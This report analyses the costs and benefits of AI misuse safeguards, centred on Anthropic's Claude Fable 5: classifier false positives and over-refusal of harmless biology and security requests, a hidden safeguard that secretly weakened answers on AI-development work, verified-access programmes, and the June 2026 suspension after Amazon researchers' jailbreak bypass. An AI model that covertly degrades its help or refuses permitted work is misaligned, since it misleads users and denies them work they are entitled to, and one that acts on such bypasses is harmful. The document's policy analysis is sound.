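Safeguards rarely stopped the skilled people in these reports outright. One exception was a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The criminal never reached it, but did steal keys to existing models. Safeguards also reduced the help the bird flu researcher got and forced the virologists' platform to send some of its questions elsewhere. In the espionage and extortion cases, Anthropic noticed the attackers and banned their accounts, but only after they had stolen data. Skilled people who gave up after a few refusals would not appear in the reports, so the published cases probably make safeguards look weaker against this group than they are.

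## What do safeguards cost, and who pays?

Very few chatbot users want to do harm, so safeguards also stop many harmless users, including researchers, programmers and patients with good reasons to ask. Developers pay for the filters and sometimes delay their products, and companies that want to use the best models may have to let the developer store their conversations.

### Why filters block so many harmless requests

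Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the rest. These figures are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05 percent refusal rate on real queries. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95 of them and blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 50 for each harmful one it catches.

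The next table compares this filter, in the middle row, with two other invented settings.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 1,000 | about 13 |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | about 270 |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | about 11,000 |

Catching the last four harmful requests means blocking another 45,000 harmless ones. That might be reasonable if one of the four could lead to an epidemic, but not if all four would lead to petty theft. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful from harmless requests.

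An average rate also doesn't show whose requests are blocked. If all 5,000 wrongly blocked requests were among the 100,000 about biology, biologists would have 5 percent of their requests wrongly blocked and everyone else would have none.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set the model's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users, so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

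The margin also limits what some jailbreaks achieve. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers unblocks requests that Anthropic already considered probably harmless. Anthropic says this happened with the technique that led to the model's suspension in June.

For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
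| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
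| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second category is the hardest because the right answer depends on who is asking. A bank may hire someone to break into its network and report the weak points. That person's requests can look the same as a thief's, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check whether the bank agreed.

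These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or other hacking, or general financial crime such as stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Their large safety margin makes security work harder without protecting victims of an ordinary romance scam. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some topics outside the four categories, but doesn't specify which.

### How often Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model

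When Fable 5's classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from a weaker model, which at first was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure came from early data, and it isn't a false positive rate because it includes requests that the classifiers were right to block.

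It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of requests, a session of 100 requests has about a 5 percent chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.9995^100). A programmer who leaves the model working for hours is therefore more likely to be wrongly blocked than someone who asks a single question.

Outside testers ran into the classifiers more often. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in about 8 percent of its tasks, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35 percent. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. These tests contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's average but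 give a better idea of what a scientist would have experienced.

When a safeguard blocks a question, how much the user loses depends on whether another model answers instead. With the weaker Opus 4.8 answering some questions, Fable 5 scored only 3.5 percent higher than Opus 4.8 alone on Artificial Analysis's index, so users may lose little when a simple question goes to the fallback. Programmers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got only a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent.

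Users soon published examples of harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported customers' complaints and noted that similar refusals had annoyed security researchers after earlier releases. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the disease modeller Mike Famulare reported a fallback on his first message. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes basic questions about cancer triggering a fallback. A statistics calculator for clinical trial data triggered one for the software engineer Addy Osmani. He thought the classifiers had a reasonable aim but blocked too much around each dangerous subject.

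These examples show what kinds of mistakes the classifiers made but not how often they made them, because people rarely post about requests that worked. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Limits that users could not see

When Fable 5 detected work on building advanced AI models, another safeguard deliberately weakened its help without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

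Such a small share caused so much anger partly because people couldn't tell whether they were in it. If a model's answers may have been deliberately weakened, a researcher has to doubt every poor one. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* made the same distinction, describing the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views and the hidden one as the damaging part.

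Anthropic hid the limits for a practical reason. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it to learn where it stops. A hidden safeguard can cover less and so block fewer harmless requests.

### Narrowing the biology filters

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company feared sophisticated groups could disguise weapons work as ordinary research, which often uses the same methods. Scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

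In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that such filters would keep people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. This overstates the effect on people using Anthropic's apps, who still got an answer from Opus 4.8, but a student or patient with a harmless question gains nothing from being sent to a weaker model. The biologist also accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk without good public evidence of its models' skill in biology.

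On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

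Most professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That could be a large loss, since Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. No outside group has confirmed that figure.

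The 85 percent figure measures convenience and leaves out how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rates for the old or new version. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or Anthropic accepted slightly more risk.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, promises users of the company's coding tool about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards than on Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws that Fable 5 had to leave alone. Fable 5.1 still can't write code to exploit them.

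### Compute, staff and delay

Computing power is now one of the smaller costs, since Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1 percent to the cost of running a model. Skilled staff are harder to find. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards.

Safeguards can also delay a release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first model of the Mythos class only to selected organisations because it did not yet have strong enough protections for public use. A public version followed less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Most people and companies had to wait, but the selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

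### Lost defensive work

Blocking hacking requests also takes a tool away from the people who defend computer systems. Fable 5's rules hurt defenders especially, because the rules were meant to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find, and those are the flaws for which defenders most need the stronger model. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers, and its September change allowed much more of this work.

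Defenders also have fewer ways around a block than attackers. A criminal can try a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight model, while a security worker who tries a jailbreak may breach a contract and lose the employer's account. Both can use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did after closed models misclassified its investigation of a break-in as an attack. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired because a model refused to help, so we can't compare this loss with the attacks the same filters prevented.

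### Watching what users write

A monitor that looks for patterns across many conversations needs a record of them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers. The company promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it.

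Even if another company stores a bank's or hospital's records carefully, an employee could misuse them or a hacker could steal them. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected.

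Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records on cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems still check for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects privacy better, but it works poorly if the customer or one of the reviewers is the one misusing the model. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and until then let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data stored. For those customers, it gave up at least some of the protection that the 30-day rule was meant to provide.

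Ordinary users have less bargaining power. More than 100 companies helped Anthropic develop the new system, which it offers only to businesses.

### False confidence

People may also take fewer precautions if they believe AI companies have dealt with misuse. Anthropic announced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Someone who read only that might not realise that its cyber classifiers don't cover most scams, or that criminals can use other models.

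Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns business customers that they depend on the safeguards but don't operate them. A customer can't adjust the filters and may not notice if one stops working. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons failed to run on contractors' conversations for 11 months before the lapse became public.

No study described here measures how much false confidence safeguards create. Developers could easily reduce it by stating which crimes their filters don't cover, as Anthropic does in its list of cyber uses. But few people who might receive a fraudulent message will read that list.

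### How verified access lowers these costs

A filter blocks honest professionals because it can't verify who they are. Under verified access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose, then gives that user a less restricted version of the model.

In the invented example with 10 million requests, the filter caught 95 of 100 harmful requests and blocked 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose 4,000 of those 5,000 came from security workers and biologists. If the developer verifies all these users and lifts the filter for them, only 1,000 harmless requests are still blocked. If two of the 100 harmful requests also come from verified accounts, the filter checks only the other 98 and catches about 93, so about two more harmful requests get through than before.

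Anthropic's main example is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with a limited group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software. They first received Claude Mythos Preview and could upgrade in June to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned separate access for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters removed but the cyber filters left on, so a biologist who misused it would still not get unrestricted help with hacking.

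Anthropic has since set up a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which are open, or will open, to applicants outside Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a newer Mythos model for vetted organisations and says that security teams can now apply to use advanced cyber abilities on several models, including the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. George Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber before applying to Anthropic's cyber programme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted models to selected institutions after examining their controls, including those for biosafety and security. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial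 work.

### Who gets left out

Checks on identity and purpose favour people who work for established organisations. OpenAI's life science programme accepts only institutions that have service agreements with the company. A self-employed security tester, a student or a scientist at a small laboratory may have an equally good reason to use the model but find it harder to prove. Liu's account suggests that individuals can at least apply to the cyber programmes.

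Access also depends on nationality. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it let only a set of US organisations use the model and was still working with the US government to admit others. After the earlier Mythos 5 returned in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that it was unclear whether the European Union would get access. A hospital in Spain may run the same software as one in Texas. If only American defenders can use the best model to search that software for flaws, the Spanish hospital depends on them to share what they find.

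Approved users still have to pay for access. Mythos 5 launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but Forrester still expects such models to widen the gap between organisations that can afford advanced security tools and those that can't. The poorest defenders often need the most help. They still get some of the benefit, because when a large company fixes a widely used program, every customer who installs the update is safer.

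### Stolen and misused access

Verified accounts attract criminals because they have fewer restrictions. Criminals have already stolen customers' keys to Claude and used them. Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't describe anyone stealing verified access to a Mythos model, but few organisations had such access during the period it covers.

Verification also can't guarantee what an approved person will do later. An employee of a security company could use the company's access to attack a rival, and a scientist could hand an account to someone Anthropic had rejected. People can also use fake identities. The operator of the covert platform for virologists returned under new names within weeks of a ban.

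Developers can limit the damage by keeping other safeguards in place. Anthropic's life sciences programme relaxes only the restrictions that affect professional biology research, and a developer can still monitor verified accounts for work that doesn't match what the user applied to do. But it has to monitor them more closely than ordinary accounts, because someone who misuses a verified account no longer needs a jailbreak. Professionals who want fewer refusals may therefore have to give up more privacy, and a developer that admits more of them has more accounts to protect.

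## How should the reduction in risk be weighed against the costs?

A developer can count the requests its safeguards block, but it can only estimate the harm they prevent, which depends on what people could do without the model. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this after researchers found a way around some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the public lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

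### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Identify the threat. Describe the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm people already do without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
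4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the existing harm in spite of those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions behind the answer and how uncertain it is.

The researchers rated the marginal risk as low for criminals searching software for flaws. Criminals already had automated tools for this, defenders could use AI models to find and fix the same flaws, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model. The researchers rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open-weight models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

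The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is no longer reliable. It relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic now describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the best closed models in hacking.

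A developer can evaluate a safeguard by going through the six steps twice, once for the model without the safeguard and once with it. The difference between the two results is the harm the safeguard prevents. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe because its developer could block misuse, since people can get past the safeguards on closed models too.

The researchers checked seven earlier analyses of misuse and found that six had not gone through all the steps. They acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and covers only dangers already identified.

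### When the baseline moves

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a company may release any model that raises the risk of serious cyberattacks by less than 10 percent over the tools people already have. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 8 percent, all ten are allowed, but together they more than double it (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16).

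Competition weakens each company's reason to improve its safeguards. Suppose two companies' models can help with the same crime and have equally weak safeguards. Each company can truthfully claim that strengthening its own safeguards would prevent very little harm, because misusers would switch to the other model. But if both companies strengthened their safeguards, they could prevent much of the harm.

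Some developers have written this reasoning into their rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

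Such clauses can save users from pointless refusals, but they also let a careless company lower the standard for others. FAR.AI needed only about $58 to find a universal jailbreak on the weakest of four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a person could find the components of some of its jailbreaks by searching for about 15 minutes. If other companies treated that model as the baseline, they would have little reason to protect their own models any better.

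Outsiders may also struggle to check whether a company has applied such a clause fairly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

A rising baseline lowers the marginal risk of the next jailbreak, but whether it is worrying depends on what raised it. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the baseline rose because a software flaw became public in December 2021. Attackers gained knowledge, but defenders learned what to repair, so the total risk may have fallen. If the baseline rises because a rival releases a poorly protected model, attackers gain a tool and many victims may be no safer than before, so the total risk may rise.

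One remedy is to measure some risks against a fixed standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards if a model could otherwise enable serious harm. These thresholds don't have to change when a rival developer releases a similar model.

A company that kept using the fixed 2021 baseline would still block questions about Log4Shell, which would annoy security workers without protecting anyone. A moving baseline is therefore better for deciding whether one company should block one kind of request, but governments also need a fixed baseline to see whether the total risk has grown.

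### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave selected security partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found a bypass that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models were subject to export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that the controls barred customers outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic couldn't tell which users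 were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The public knows only part of the government's reasoning. Anthropic says the order did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports Sacks's account. It also says that the news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence supported this.

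Anthropic argued in its defence that the bypass added little risk beyond what other models already posed. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin.

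Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported this view after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking questions that defenders would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also quotes an unnamed person who called the order "a de-facto licensing regime", meaning that companies might in practice need the government's permission to offer a model.

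Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. They are weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because an attacker could have used it on other software, where Fable 5 might have found flaws that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such ability, but people without Amazon's report could not repeat the test or try the bypass on harder programs. A model also finds a flaw more easily if someone tells it where to look, and Anthropic does not say how much information it gave the other models.

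Outsiders could not check the government's claims either. If a hostile group was already using the bypass, officials had more reason to act quickly. But the group would have gained little if weaker models could do the same work. The Pentagon had earlier named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and officials had argued publicly with the company about surveillance and autonomous weapons. This history may make people suspect a political motive, but it isn't evidence of one.

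The order was also a strange response to a jailbreak. It would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, and any of them could have tried the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users needed no bypass because Anthropic had already lifted the restrictions for them. The order makes more sense if officials were worried about foreigners using such capable models at all.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier to block Amazon's technique.

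Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This supports Anthropic's view of its safeguards in general, but doesn't show how dangerous this particular bypass was. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier makes ordinary programming harder and prevents almost no harm. Anthropic may still have thought this was worth accepting to get its model back.

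### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

The dispute went on longer partly because the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, later released version 1.0 of its own scale. Both scales cover only hacking and use four similar measures.

| What it measures | Anthropic's name | The Forum's name |
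|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily someone can turn it into a working attack | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily someone can find or obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

In Anthropic's draft, assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed one extremely dangerous flaw or could be combined with other known jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

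Assessors score each measure from 0 to 3 on the Forum's scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the scores fall into two groups, severity and likelihood, and that assessors add the two together to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find one family of flaws in web software, clearly better than existing tools can. Using it takes some skill and several attempts. A researcher finds the jailbreak after weeks of expensive work and tells only the developer. Later somebody posts it online, and later still a free tool can do the same job. The jailbreak's scores on the Forum's scale might be as follows.

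| Measure | While secret | After someone posts it | After a free tool matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Result | 4 out of 12 | 7 out of 12 | Lowest rating |

The jailbreak does the same thing throughout. Its rating rises from 4 to 7 when it is posted online, because more people can use it, then drops because the free tool makes it unnecessary. A developer could use the rise to decide that a repair can't wait. But the drop would be bad news for anyone running web software, because attackers would have a tool that no AI company could take away.

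Adding scores can also produce a misleading ranking. A secret jailbreak that unlocks everything a model can do might score 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope and 0 on the other two measures. Its total of 6 would be lower than the published web jailbreak's 7, although the secret one would do far more damage if a hostile state obtained it. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by allowing assessors to raise a rating.

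By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass produced no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. Officials who thought it gave attackers something new would have rated it higher. With a shared scale, both sides would have known what they had to test, though they would still have disagreed.

An obvious weakness is that the companies rate their own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people will doubt any scale owned by the companies it rates, and proposes giving the work to an independent industry body. Its author is a founding member of one such body's project to score weaknesses in AI systems, so he isn't neutral either.

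He also draws on the history of CVSS, the system that has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS scores don't show whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is important. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Jailbreak scales could fail in the same way. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot may only embarrass its owner, but the same technique could let an attacker do serious damage with a model that controls a company's servers.

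### A break-even calculation

Judging whether a safeguard is worthwhile requires measuring the harm and the inconvenience in the same units, which a severity rating doesn't do.

All the figures in this example are invented. A filter blocks 500,000 harmless requests a year, and each costs the user $1 in lost time or a worse answer, for a total of $500,000. The filter breaks even if

reduction in yearly chance of harm × cost of the harm = $500,000

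To justify its cost, the filter has to lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.005 percentage points (1 in 20,000) or prevent five $100,000 frauds a year.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed reduction. If the filter lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points, it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, ten times what it costs. If it lowers the chance by 0.0005 percentage points, it prevents only $50,000, a tenth of what it costs. Nobody could tell these cases apart by observation, since even the larger reduction would prevent only one disaster every 2,000 years on average.

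The filter also can't remove more risk than the model adds. The next table shows what share of that risk the filter would have to prevent to break even.

| Yearly chance of disaster added by the unprotected model | Share the filter must prevent |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 5% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 50% |
| 0.005 percentage points | 100% |
| 0.001 percentage points | Cannot break even |

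If the added risk is at the level in the top row, even a filter that most determined people get past could be worth having. At the level in the bottom row, a perfect filter would recover only a fifth of its cost. Uplift trials are the best evidence about which row is realistic, but the results of the largest laboratory trial were consistent with either a substantial benefit to novices or none.

The $1 figure is just as uncertain. A programmer who can rephrase a question loses a few seconds, while a drug researcher may lose days. At $10 per blocked request, the filter would need to lower the chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points or prevent 50 frauds to break even. Blocking security workers can also cause harm directly. If the filter keeps them from repairing flaws that then lead to two $100,000 break-ins, it has to prevent seven frauds instead of five to break even at $1 per blocked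 request.

Some people would reject the calculation for disasters. A loss of $10 billion that includes thousands of deaths is arguably worse than 100,000 separate frauds of $100,000, because no insurance or compensation can undo the deaths. This is a reason to accept a filter that costs more than it saves on average. But the same argument could justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough, so people who use it still need some evidence that the model makes the disaster more likely.

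### Why catastrophes and common crimes need different thresholds

The same reasoning can help a developer choose a filter's threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm prevented by blocking a harmful request, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking the request is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × c

When p is small, this means blocking any request for which p is greater than about c/H.

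Suppose one in every 10,000 harmful biology requests, if answered, would lead to the $10 billion disaster. Blocking a harmful request then prevents $1 million of expected harm on average. If blocking a harmless one costs $1, the developer should block a biology request even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If blocking a harmful fraud request prevents an average of $100 of harm, the developer should block only fraud requests with at least about a 1 percent chance of being harmful.

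In the invented filter table in the previous section, moving from the middle threshold to the lowest blocked about 11,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. If each blocked harmless request costs $1, that is about $11,000 per extra harmful request blocked, which is well worth it for these biology requests but far too much for the fraud requests. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one would cost about $270 per extra harmful request blocked, which is still too much for fraud.

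H also has to account for what people do after a refusal. If half of the blocked fraudsters get the same help elsewhere, blocking a request prevents only $50 of harm, and the threshold rises to about 2 percent. Common crimes are frequent enough for researchers to measure how often people find help elsewhere, so a developer can start with a light filter against fraud and adjust it as evidence comes in. For a biological attack, that evidence could come only after the attack, so the developer has to rely on estimates made in advance.

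### Comparing safeguards with other measures

A safeguard whose benefits cover its costs may still be a poor choice if another measure would prevent more harm. A company with a dangerous new model can release it with safeguards, restrict it to selected users or delay it. Governments can order any of these, and both companies and governments can pay for defences outside the model.

The hacking ability in the earlier example allows 100 break-ins a month and reaches open-weight models after five months. Before then, defenders with access to the new model can use it to repair weaknesses, and the repairs take effect when the open-weight model arrives. The safeguards stop 70 percent of the break-ins but also block much of the repair work. All of these figures are invented.

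| Choice | Break-ins in the first 5 months | Weaknesses repaired | Break-ins in the next 7 months | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 500 | 60% | 280 | 780 |
| Release with safeguards | 150 | 30% | 490 | 640 |
| Delay for five months | 0 | 0% | 700 | 700 |
| Restrict to selected defenders | 10 | 60% | 280 | 290 |
| Restrict access and pay for more repairs | 10 | 80% | 140 | 150 |

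Delay looks safest for five months and then becomes worse than releasing the model with safeguards, because defenders have not used the time. Restricted access does much better, but only if the selected defenders repair a lot of software that other people use. If they repair only 10 percent of the weaknesses, the total rises to 640, the same as for a release with safeguards.

The safeguards can even do net harm. If a published jailbreak lets criminals past them from the first day while defenders obey the rules, there are 500 break-ins in the first five months and 490 in the next seven. The total, 990, is higher than if the model had been released without safeguards. This is a strong argument for giving verified defenders fewer restrictions and for fixing published jailbreaks quickly.

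The table counts only break-ins. It leaves out everyone who would have used the model for ordinary work, and they lose the most from delay or restricted access. It also assumes that defenders can repair weaknesses in months, an assumption that doesn't hold for biological weapons.

Delay makes more sense when the developer has something specific to finish, such as a better classifier. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. If the proof is correct, a developer waiting for an unbreakable safeguard would wait forever. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks would be to find, and that difficulty determines how many people use them.

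Defences outside the model also work against people who never use a protected model. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case measures later in the process could work better. Checks on DNA orders, for example, also apply to someone who got instructions from a book or an open-weight model.

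But an AI company can't make a bank delay a suspicious payment or a hospital install an update. It can adjust its own filters within days, so safeguards may be the best measure available to the company even when outside defences would be the better investment for society. A government can influence both safeguards and outside defences. If spending $500,000 on payment checks would prevent eight $100,000 frauds, the government should choose the checks over the filter that prevents five, or choose both if together they are worth their combined cost.

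A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. That would have been impossible if people had downloaded the model. A developer can therefore accept more uncertainty when releasing a hosted model than when releasing an open-weight one.

That option is valuable only if someone uses it on good evidence, because an unnecessary suspension deprives defenders of a tool and a late one gives attackers more time to use it. Since the June order, Anthropic has promised selected government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so the agencies can test both before release. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.
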